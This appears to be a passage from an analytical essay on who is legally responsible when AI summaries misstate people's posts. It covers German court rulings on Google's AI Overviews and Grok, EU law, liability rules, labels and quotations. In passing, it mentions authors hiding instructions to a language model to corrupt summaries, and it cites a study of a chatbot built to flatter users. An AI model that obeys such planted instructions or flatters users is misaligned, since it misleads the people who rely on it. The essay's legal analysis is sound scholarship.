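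A general warning that a summary may contain errors should not be enough on its own to defeat a claim. It doesn't identify the false sentence, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing the same warning on every page. Platforms also offer summaries so that people can avoid reading the originals, which weakens the argument that no reasonable person would rely on one. A warning can still matter when a user has seen it and the answer looks doubtful, as in Walters. It may help either side on the question of fault, since it shows that the company took some care but also that it knew its text could be wrong.

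### Lawsuits that end before a ruling

A Canadian case might have avoided the dispute over fault. In February 2026 the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) lists the crimes he says the overview falsely attributed to him, including sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. Canadian claimants do not ordinarily have to prove negligence or actual malice. Once they show that defamatory words about them reached somebody else, the law presumes that the words were false and caused damage, and the defendant has to justify them.

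MacIsaac's lawsuit will not test how those rules apply to an AI summary, because he filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026. Powless (2026) reported the filing the following month in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

Settlements may remove other strong cases from the courts. Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025, and the company took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, told reporters that she expected AI companies to settle any case where they were vulnerable, because one verdict could encourage many more claims.

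New lawsuits may still lead courts to address the ordinary errors found in summaries. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes what Volokh counted as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in American courts. Both allege that an AI mischaracterized real material rather than made up a story.

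## How European courts and regulators treat AI summaries

German courts have gone further than American ones in deciding who is responsible for an AI summary, partly because they can act faster. A claimant in Germany can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that bans a text while the wider dispute continues, and does not have to prove that the platform was at fault. Regional courts ruled on four such requests between September 2025 and June 2026. Those in Hamburg and Munich granted injunctions, while those in Frankfurt and Berlin refused them.

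These rulings rest on limited evidence because the claimants only had to make their facts credible, not prove them fully. Preliminary cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so the lower courts may keep disagreeing until someone brings an ordinary lawsuit.

### The hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, exempts three kinds of intermediary from liability for information that their users supply. Article 4 covers services that only transmit it, such as internet providers, and Article 5 covers those that keep temporary copies to speed up transmission. Article 6, the hosting exemption, covers services that store information at a user's request. A host loses this exemption if it knows the information is illegal and fails to act promptly. When someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware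 of facts that made the illegality apparent.

An AI summary does not fit this rule well. When Dana posted her accusation against the roofer Lee Marsh, she asked the platform to store her post, but neither she nor any other user supplied the summary. According to the Act's preamble, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service itself. A platform can reply that the summary only repackages Dana's post, much as platforms argue under Section 230.

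A platform that won that argument might still have to remove the text, because Article 6(4) allows courts to order even an exempt host to end or prevent an infringement. The exemption is therefore mainly a defence against damages, and German courts decide on injunctions under their own rules.

### Adoption

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which courts also apply to attacks on reputation, requires someone whose own conduct causes the harm to stop, even if she was not careless. Someone who only contributes to another person's wrong has a lighter responsibility. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act on a page in its results only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

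A platform loses this lighter treatment if it adopts the content. LG München I (2026), the judgment of the Munich regional court, quotes the test from the 2018 decision, under which a service adopts content if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the service has visibly taken responsibility for it. The Federal Court of Justice added that judges should be cautious about finding adoption.

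Section 230 protection depends on who created the information, but whether a platform has adopted a claim as its own depends largely on how the claim looks to readers. A platform that drops "he says" from a summary is therefore more likely to have adopted the claim.

### The Munich case

The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 (file number 26 O 869/26) concerns two related publishing companies. One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When a user typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam").

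According to the publishers, that search produced an AI Overview on 20 January 2026 that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A search on 26 January produced another "Yes", followed by text about signs of scams. Together, the two Overviews contained accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, charged for services after phone calls that never took place and often changed their name. They also connected the publishers with other firms, though no page that Google linked to did so. The top source was a law firm's warning about somebody else and did not mention the publishers.

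The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they completed. According to the publishers, the search still returned a similar text on 10 February. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later searches brought up a different Overview, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts.

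Google argued that the new text made an injunction unnecessary. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the old claims returned, and could not rule out that they would. The court banned eight statements about one company and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

### The court's reasons

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in this case as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. Google wanted the court to apply the lighter liability rule for search engines, but the court held that each Overview was Google's own statement.

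The reasoning began with the form of the text. The Overviews answered the user's query with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. The linked pages did not organise the material this way. This reason would be weak on its own, since even a faithful summary uses its own words and needs some structure.

The court gave more weight to the new claims. The claim that the publishers were connected with the other firms first appeared in the output of Google's software, so Google could not be passing on someone else's statement. The court also pointed out that only Google could influence the software, which it had chosen to offer.

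The judges explained why the 2018 decision did not help Google. The Federal Court of Justice had excused search engines partly because they have no contact with the people behind the pages and so cannot easily find out whether a page is lawful. To check an Overview, however, Google only has to compare it with the pages it draws on. The court did not require Google to verify every page on the web. Researchers already run the same comparison on thousands of summaries to test their faithfulness.

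The Federal Court of Justice had also worried that heavy duties would endanger search engines, which people need to use the internet. The Munich court considered AI Overviews unnecessary because users can still find pages through ordinary links. At the hearing, Google claimed that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it offered no evidence.

The court's last reason was that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. The linked sites had not made the false claim, and Google could leave it online. This is perhaps the court's best argument, and it applies equally to misreported posts, such as the jokes about Klay Thompson.

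Google also cited a 2013 decision that a search engine usually becomes responsible for an autocomplete suggestion only once it knows of a possible violation. The court found that an AI Overview goes further than autocomplete because it gives the user an answer rather than a suggested search.

### Links, warnings and notice

Google argued that the links show users where the information comes from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I accepted that users could check the links, but held that users' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. German press law already protects people against a false headline when some readers see only the front page. An Overview, like a headline, can be understood on its own, and the court noted that nothing in the text indicated that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users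 had to check every link.

A platform could therefore argue that a prominent warning would have changed the result, though the comparison with headlines suggests that a general warning would not help much.

In paragraph 45, the court wrote that it might be worth considering whether the duty to check a particular statement arises only once someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not compared the Overview with its sources. The court did reject limiting the duty to obvious violations.

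This passage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, because someone who makes a false statement of their own must normally stop without waiting for a complaint. If the duty begins only with notice, Google is not responsible for an error until somebody spots it, and a post author like Sam Chapman may never see it. The court also did not decide whether Google would owe damages, which usually require negligence or intent under German law.

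### Reviews, opinions and insinuations

Some of the accusations may have been based on customers' posts. Google submitted reviews complaining of unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, but the court was not persuaded, because a few reviews by unknown users did not show that the claims were true. In any case, Google had adopted the claims by turning them into statements that did not appear in that form in the reviews.

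This could make it risky for a platform to merge a few people's complaints into one sentence, such as "Customers say Marsh keeps their deposits". Under the Munich reasoning, the platform would probably have to show that the general claim was true, because German law puts this burden on whoever spreads a factual claim that damages someone's reputation.

The court treated other parts of the text, including the claim about dubious practices, as opinion. German law strongly protects opinions, but the court gave this one less protection because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The court also gave weight to the fact that the opinion rested on a false claim, the supposed connection with the other firms.

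The publishers lost on two points. The court did not consider it damaging enough to say that a company works with a debt collector, so the publishers had to show that this was false, and they had not done so. They also objected to a claim that the Overviews did not state but that readers might infer. The court refused to ban it because an implied claim is unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and the text forces readers to infer it. Under that rule, Bernie Sanders would find it hard to challenge Grok's answer about the year of his photos for making him look dishonest, although he could still challenge the wrong year.

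### Grok's reply about Campact

The Hamburg court reached a similar result in a much shorter decision about Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the claim that Campact, a campaigning association, got a high proportion of its money from the federal government. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact obtained an injunction against xAI.

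LG Hamburg (2025), an order of 23 September, records that Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and that xAI offered nothing to show otherwise. Grok's reply was still online at the time. The court did not accept that users would discount the reply because an AI had written it. It considered that users would, if anything, find it more convincing, because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

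The court held in one sentence that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account it operated. The court did not examine how Grok had produced the reply or what its sources contained, although the reply named a German news programme and parliamentary reports. The court's reasoning would therefore cover almost anything on Grok's account, including the verdicts and explanations that users request beneath other people's posts.

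The ruling may be less useful to people outside Germany. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court accepted the case because the reply was in German, was aimed at German users and concerned a German association. The court did not rely on Grok's availability in Germany alone.

### Perfume imitations and a surgical procedure

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took almost the opposite view of the same Google feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a judgment of 1 June (52 O 62/26), a perfume company complained about the results of searches for "scent twins", cheap imitations of famous perfumes. Google's AI Overviews and its conversational AI Mode listed imitations of the company's brands and linked to the sellers.

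The company relied on European Union trademark law, which lets the owner of a mark act against someone who uses it. A service uses a mark only if it actively controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The court found that Google met neither condition. It reasoned that the many links, excerpts and preview images show average users that an Overview is a new format for search results. In the court's view, these users do not expect Google to write anything of its own, so Google does not have to distance itself from the text. The court also said explicitly that Google had not adopted the content.

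It also held that Google did not determine what the text contained, because this depended on what other people had published. That is hard to reconcile with how the feature works, since Google's ranking systems select the pages and its model writes the sentences. It would be fairer to say that nobody had shown Google favouring its advertisers' pages.

But the summaries repeated comparisons that the linked sites had in fact made between their products and the famous brands, and the perfume company did not accuse Google of misreporting them. The Berlin court therefore did not have to consider a false claim that appeared only in the summary. The company had also made clear that its case was not about Google failing to act after a complaint.

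In the Frankfurt case, decided on 10 September 2025, plastic surgeons objected to an allegedly false claim in an AI Overview about penis enlargement (PPC Land, *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*). One sentence stated that the hidden part of the penis "is severed and moved to the outside", which suggested that surgeons cut through the organ itself. Bullet points directly below explained that surgeons only loosen the ligaments holding it in place. The court read the text as a whole, found it "ultimately not false" and refused the injunction.

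The surgeons had sued under competition law, alleging that Google was abusing its dominant position. They lost, but the court considered it "entirely possible" that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, this gives companies a way to use antitrust law against false AI texts. The Frankfurt judges also doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over what its AI produced, which puts them closer to Munich than to Berlin on that point.

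### A rule that fits the rulings

| Court | Law applied | AI text | Relation to the facts or sources | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Competition | How surgeons perform an operation | Not false when read as a whole | Refused |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Reputation | Campact's funding | xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true | Granted |
| Munich, May 2026 | Reputation | A publisher's alleged scams and links to other firms | Linked pages did not connect the publisher with the firms | Mostly granted |
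| Berlin, June 2026 | Trademark | Imitations of famous perfumes | Matched the linked pages | Refused |

The law firm SKW Schwarz has tried to reconcile the Munich and Berlin rulings. It thinks both courts apply the same principle, under which a provider that appears to be making its own statement is liable as if it had written the content itself. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the rulings as part of an emerging debate about how far providers are responsible for generated answers.

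A narrower rule would explain the results in Frankfurt, Munich and Berlin. Under it, a platform is responsible for a summary as its own statement when the text, read as a whole, makes a false claim that goes beyond its sources. The Munich Overview made such a claim, the perfume lists did not, and the surgical text was not false. The rule also fits the Hamburg order, though that court did not compare Grok's reply with any source.

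A narrow rule would hold a platform fully responsible only for what its summary adds to the original post. The Munich court did not quite state that rule, since the judges also relied on Google's wording and structure. The two approaches could lead to different results when a summary faithfully repeats a false accusation. "Dana says roofer Lee Marsh stole her $4,000 deposit" adds nothing to Dana's post, so under the narrow rule the platform would have only the lighter duties of an intermediary. A court that emphasised the platform's own wording might hold it fully responsible, even though "Dana says" attributes the accusation to her.

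Trademark law alone could also explain the Berlin result, without this rule. Suppose an Overview falsely stated that a famous perfume house made one of the imitations itself, and no linked page contained the claim. If a court still found that Google had not used the trademark, the Berlin ruling would depend on trademark law, not on whether a summary matches its sources.

A third case might involve a misleading first line with a correction hidden behind "Show more". The Frankfurt court counted the rest of the text in Google's favor, but the Munich court was concerned about people who read only the headline. A correction that users must click to see is probably closer to the inside pages of a newspaper than to the bullet points in the Frankfurt case.

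### Google's appeal

The Munich ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported it on 12 June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes Google as saying that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews work. The Decoder objects that Google did not explain how to distinguish the two. An official copy of the ruling (LG München I), dated 31 August 2026, lists no decision on an appeal.

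An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court, whose decision is final in a preliminary case. The court could uphold the injunction solely because no source contained the alleged connection, without deciding whether every AI Overview is Google's own statement. Google would still have to stop making these claims, but the ruling would help later claimants less.

### Accuracy as a data protection right

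The publishers could not use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because it protects people and not companies. Most post authors are people, and they can bring a GDPR claim without showing damage to their reputation. The regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Nowak, a case about an exam script, that this can include opinions. A sentence about what Ruth thinks of vaccine mandates is therefore personal data about Ruth if readers could work out who she is.

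Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, a person can demand that the controller correct inaccurate data and fill in incomplete data. The controller normally has a month to respond and cannot usually charge a fee. If the controller refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for any distress or financial loss the violation caused.

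These rights could help Ruth with two of the summaries of her post. She could ask for a correction of "Former opponent of vaccine mandate admits she was wrong" because it is inaccurate, although she would probably lose a defamation case over it. "User marched against vaccine mandate and calls firing nurses unjust" contains no false statement, but it leaves out her doubts. The right to have incomplete data completed could cover this omission.

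The law's idea of accuracy also suits reports of what people have said. In Nowak, the Court of Justice explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew, so the candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong answers afterwards. By the same reasoning, the summary "He says the bridge will close on Monday" is accurate data about the man who posted that claim, even though the bridge closes on Tuesday.

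Posts about politics or religion may have extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the processing of data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs unless the person has clearly made the data public. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the restriction applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. If a summary presents a woman's mockery of an anti-immigrant slogan as support for it, she can argue that the exception does not apply, because she never held that opinion and so never made it public. No court appears to have applied this argument to an AI summary, and a platform might answer that her ironic post was public.

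A platform also cannot assume that the hosting exemption will protect it from such claims. In Russmedia, a December 2025 case about a false and degrading advertisement on an online marketplace, the Court of Justice held that the operator could not use the exemption in the European Union's older e-commerce rules to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

Making a correction last is harder. A platform can delete a stored title, but an AI Overview may change the next time someone searches, as the Munich publishers found within a week. To comply effectively, a platform would have to keep the same error from coming back, perhaps by blocking certain claims about a person or by checking each new summary against the person's original post.

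Platforms can also invoke freedom of expression and information, which the GDPR requires countries to reconcile with data protection. In a 2022 case about ordinary search results, the Court of Justice required people who wanted links removed to provide reasonable evidence that the information was manifestly inaccurate. The author of a summarized post can often do this by producing the post. This is harder when readers disagree about what the post meant, since a regulator may not want to rule on whether a joke was obvious.

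### Systemic risks

Lawsuits and correction requests deal with one text at a time, but some problems with AI summaries appear only across many summaries. For example, Grok's explanations tend to support pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, but a post author cannot sue over that tendency. The Digital Services Act imposes separate duties for this kind of problem on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

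Article 34 requires these services to assess the systemic risks of their design and algorithms at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover, among other things, the spread of illegal content and any harm to fundamental rights, civic debate or elections. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as redesigning a feature or testing and adjusting its algorithms.

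A serious assessment of a summary feature would measure how often it reverses people's positions, and whether it does so more often for one political side or in one language. The Act sets no maximum error rate, and the companies carry out the assessments themselves, subject to a yearly independent audit. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. An author whose post is misreported cannot force the Commission to act and receives none of the fine.

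In March 2024 the Commission asked Google Search, Bing and six large social and video platforms how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including false answers. Two months later it demanded internal documents from Microsoft about Bing's generative AI features. In January 2026 it opened formal proceedings over X's use of Grok, but its main concern was sexualised images of real people, not wrong answers about posts.

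The Commission's most direct action on AI Overviews is a competition case. PPC Land reports that the Commission opened proceedings in December 2025 to examine whether Google was using publishers' content without appropriate compensation or a way to opt out. If publishers gain a real choice about whether Google summarizes them, they could avoid being misreported. That would not help people who post on someone else's platform and have no say in its agreements with Google.

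### Labels under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires some labels but does not make anyone liable for a false summary. The Munich court held that the Act's rules did not affect the publishers' claim, because at most they would have let the publishers complain to a regulator in addition to their existing rights.

The labelling duties are in Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated text in a form that other software can detect. For systems already on the market, negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay this requirement until 2 December. Systems that do not substantially alter the meaning of the material they receive are exempt. A platform might claim this exemption for its summaries, but the claim would be hard to defend for a summary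 that presented a joke as a report of a crime.

Anyone who uses AI to publish text that informs the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that the text is AI-generated. This probably covers many summaries of political posts, but not a title for a video of a rabbit. They don't have to disclose this if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A platform that relied on this exception would have trouble arguing in a German court that it had not adopted the summary as its own.

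## How responsibility can be divided and errors corrected

American and German courts decide who is liable for an AI summary mainly by asking who created the text or presented it as their own. That does not settle who should prevent or correct errors, because several people usually contribute to each error.

### Causing an error, deserving blame and having to pay

The fans who joked about Klay Thompson's bricks helped cause X's false crime story, since Grok would have had nothing to misread without their posts. That makes them causally responsible, but nobody would blame them, because they had no reason to expect their jokes to become a news item. Moral responsibility depends on what someone should have done differently. Legal responsibility is a duty the law imposes, such as paying damages or removing a text, and it does not always require blame. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in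 LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that under strict liability, a court ignores how much care the defendant took.

Ordinary people also distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. It also draws on a psychological theory that people blame someone for an unintended harm based on that person's duty and ability to prevent it.

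These intuitions can be unfair to the person closest to the machine. In four experiments with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a mistake when her teammate was an AI than when her teammate was another human. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controls. The French politician Aymeric Caron was in that position when people accused him of disinformation because Grok had misdated his photograph.

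People may assign blame differently when they think about the company behind the software. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a scenario lowered participants' ratings of the human user's role but hardly changed their judgment of the AI. Someone reading a wrong answer beneath a post sees the names of the post's author and the chatbot, but not the names of the engineers who built the chatbot.

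### Who could have prevented the error

A fair division of responsibility should depend on who controlled the text, who could foresee the error, who benefits from the feature, and who could most easily prevent mistakes.

| | Control | Foresight | Benefit | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Chooses the posts, the instructions and whether to show the result | Knows that some summaries will be wrong, but not which | Keeps users' attention | One automated check per summary |
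| Model supplier | Trains the model, but may not see how a customer uses it | Knows the model's typical errors | Earns fees | High, but every customer gains |
| User who asked | Chooses the question | Little, if the question is neutral | Gets a quick answer | Low, but a better question may not prevent the error |
| Post author | Wrote the post, but not the summary | Often does not know that a summary exists | Usually little | Would have to write for software as well as people |
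| Reader | Can open the original | Knows that AI makes mistakes | Saves time | Small each time, but repeated by every reader |

The platform is most responsible by these tests, followed by the model's supplier if that is a separate company. If a model often drops the word "not", its supplier can fix that for every customer at once, but if a platform tells the model to write provocative titles, the platform has caused the problem. The two companies can divide the cost by contract. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that business customers already demand that AI companies cover their losses from defamation claims.

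A user who asks Grok whether a photo is real has done nothing wrong if the answer is false, but a user who coaxes a chatbot into accusing a neighbour of theft and then posts the result bears most of the blame.

Ambiguous writing alone is a poor reason to hold a post's author responsible for a wrong summary. People write for readers who share a joke or have followed a thread, and a woman mocking an anti-immigrant slogan should not have to add "I am being ironic" for software she never asked to read her post. The platform can report both readings or quote her. An author who hides instructions to a language model in her post is more responsible, because she intends to corrupt the summary.

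Readers could prevent some of the harm by opening the original post. If ten million summaries a day had only one reader each, and each check took 20 seconds, readers would spend about 56,000 hours a day on comparisons that the platform could make once per summary.

Many readers will absorb a summary's claims. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its position than those who saw none. But a reader who repeats an accusation to thousands of people should answer for that decision.

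### The case for the platform and the objections to it

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, compare an AI summary with one written by an employee. A company would be liable for mistakes in summaries its employees wrote, and excusing it when it uses software would reward it for replacing those employees. Schneier and Sanders also cite Air Canada, which had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, despite arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned the airline's own fares, so it is only loosely comparable to a summary of strangers' posts, but it shows why a company should not be able to shift its responsibility to its software.

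Holding platforms responsible for their AI summaries might lead them to withdraw useful features. Schneier and Sanders would accept this if a company cannot stand behind what its AI writes. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10% error rate. This assumes that every search produces a summary. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports that 42% of its American participants' searches did. At that rate, the figure would be about 6,700 a second, which is still far too many for people to review by hand.

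Agarwal and Sen also tested what users would lose without AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks, a browser extension removed the Overviews for some of them and closed the gap on the page so that nothing looked missing. These participants were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept the Overviews, and found it just as easy to get information. They also visited outside sites more often. On searches that would have produced an Overview, they averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.38 in the group that still saw Overviews.

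This is good evidence that losing one feature would not be a disaster, although satisfaction does not measure how much people learned. The evidence also concerns searches, and someone facing 400 comments on a video, or a disabled user who finds long threads tiring, may value a summary much more.

A second worry is that platforms would keep their features but omit too much. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. A roofer who shares his name with a convicted thief might disappear from local recommendations and lose work, even though nobody has said anything false about him. Omission is usually less damaging than a false accusation, but it could mostly affect people with common names and little online presence. Platforms could reduce the problem by showing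 ordinary links when they withhold a summary and by measuring whom they leave out.

Liability can also let powerful people silence critics. Suppose a builder with many bad reviews threatens to sue over the summary sentence "Several customers report leaks". The platform has little reason to defend the customers, so it may delete an accurate summary to avoid legal fees. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns against liability rules that work as censorship in advance, though it accepts that defamation law still matters.

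The best protection is to limit what the builder can complain about. If he had to identify a difference between the summary and the reviews, he could get "All customers report leaks" removed but not the accurate version. Any dispute about whether the roofs leaked would stay between him and the reviewers, under the existing rules for posts. This would also protect the reviewers' right to have their complaints reported correctly. The limit would not stop every threat, because even a hopeless lawsuit costs money to defend.

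Finally, a foreseeable type of error justifies precautions, even if platforms object that nobody can foresee the particular error. An engineer could predict that the software would take some jokes literally, even though none predicted that a basketball joke would become a report of vandalism. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that invented material in lawyers' court filings is a foreseeable engineering risk.

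The law firm Benesch takes a view more favourable to the companies. It notes that the court in Walters v. OpenAI found no negligence after an expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. It also suggests that liability for invented output could amount to strict liability at this stage of the technology. But leading the industry is not always enough. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

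### Strict liability, negligence and notice

Suppose a platform shows ten million summaries a day and 1% of them, or 100,000, misstate what the author expressed. A strict rule would hold the platform responsible for every error that caused a legally recognised harm, however careful the platform had been. An injured author would not have to investigate the platform's software, and the platform would have a reason to adopt any precaution that cost less than the claims it prevented. But the platform would also have a reason to stop summarising anything controversial, since it would bear the whole cost of its mistakes and receive only part of the benefit to readers.

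*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that strict liability was once the rule for defamation. It argues that today's fault-based law can already handle AI, because a claimant can point to a human mistake in designing the system or to a company that kept publishing a statement it knew was false.

Negligence depends on which precautions are reasonable. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a platform should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a platform publishes 10 million summaries a day, 100,000 of them with errors, and an automated check costs a tenth of a cent per summary and catches 80% of the errors. The check would cost $10,000 a day and catch 80,000 errors, or 12.5 cents for each. A careful platform would use it unless the average error did less than 12.5 cents' worth of harm or the check created other large problems.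 The drawback of a negligence rule is that an author whose summary was among the 20,000 missed errors may receive nothing, and proving carelessness is expensive.

The least demanding duty requires platforms to act only when someone reports an error. If a platform's summaries contain 100,000 errors a day and people report one in a thousand, 99,900 remain even if the platform corrects every error reported. If people reported ten times as many, 99% would still go uncorrected.

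The 100 reports might include many of the worst errors, since people complain more about an accusation of murder than about a clumsy title. But authors like Sam Chapman cannot report errors they never see. Complaints also arrive after the damage has begun. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how Google's AI named a newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer in the case he had illustrated. Google corrected the text quickly, but it had already been on display.

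Notice of an error still helps to prove fault. Benesch advises claimants to look for repeated false outputs and a failure to correct them after a warning, because a case based on a single error is difficult.

Some proposals combine different liability rules. *Defamation by AI* (2026) proposes that developers face heightened liability once they have notice of a specific falsehood, and that companies deploying a model take reasonable care from the start. Google would be subject to both rules for its AI Overviews because it develops and deploys the model. ORF Middle East, a think tank, proposes that the required care also depend on how sensitive the subject is, so a claim about fraud would call for more care than a playful piece of writing.

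Requiring platforms both to take reasonable care before displaying a summary and to correct errors once notified seems better than any single rule. Reasonable care is needed because many errors will never be reported, and notice lets platforms correct the errors their precautions missed. After a complaint, the platform should also have to keep the false claim from returning in different words.

### Labels

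Labels are easy to add, and platforms already use them, but a general warning that AI can make mistakes mostly repeats what people know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results and invitations to give feedback.

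*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with detailed information about the risks of using AI for health questions. Among 500 participants, the detailed versions lowered trust by nearly half a standard deviation but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the AI.

People can trust a system less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot designed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust, but they remained about as convinced that they had been right. People probably find flattery harder to discount than a summary of a stranger's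 post, so the result may not fully apply to summaries.

An AI label also doesn't show readers whether a summary is accurate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people consider them less accurate, whether or not they were true. If readers are equally suspicious of every labelled summary, accurate summaries lose as much credibility as false ones.

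Labels are more useful for showing who wrote the words. A visible "Title written by Meta's AI" would have shown readers that Jeff VanderMeer was not recommending bananas for rabbits. Apple's redesigned notifications now do something similar. A label's position also matters. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google's health disclaimer appeared only after users clicked "Show more", below the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type.

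### Source links and quotations

Readers rarely open the sources that an AI Overview cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

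The researchers matched clicks against no more than three sources per Overview, so they may have missed a few clicks. Google has since added previews to its links, which could help. Even so, clicks would have to increase many times over before links protected most post authors.

People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing data suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which 94.7% said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time and only 14 people said they always did. The two findings are compatible, because someone who checks one answer a month can truthfully say she sometimes verifies them.

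Even people whose task is to judge an answer may ignore its sources. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. With ChatGPT, which did best, students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked about 12%. The study is tiny, but it suggests that carelessness in everyday browsing doesn't fully explain why people ignore sources.

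Putting the evidence next to the claim saves readers from having to search the source for it. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts that showed exactly which part of a source supported an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who were shown retrieved passages relied less on the AI's answers than people who had only the full document. Those who were shown an AI-written explanation relied on the answers more and missed more errors, so adding such an explanation to a summary is a poor safeguard.

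The passages worked less well for answers that combined information into lists or summaries. For those answers, people with the full document were somewhat more accurate. Quotations can also leave out too much, since a platform could quote Ruth's sentence about firing nurses word for word and still omit her doubts. The simplest solution for a short post is to show all of it.

Software should also copy quotations directly from the post rather than let the model retype them. A basic text comparison would have caught the "non, non" that Gemini added to Radio France's joke. This costs platforms almost nothing, so they have little excuse for putting quotation marks around words that are not in the post.

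### Checking before display and declining to summarize

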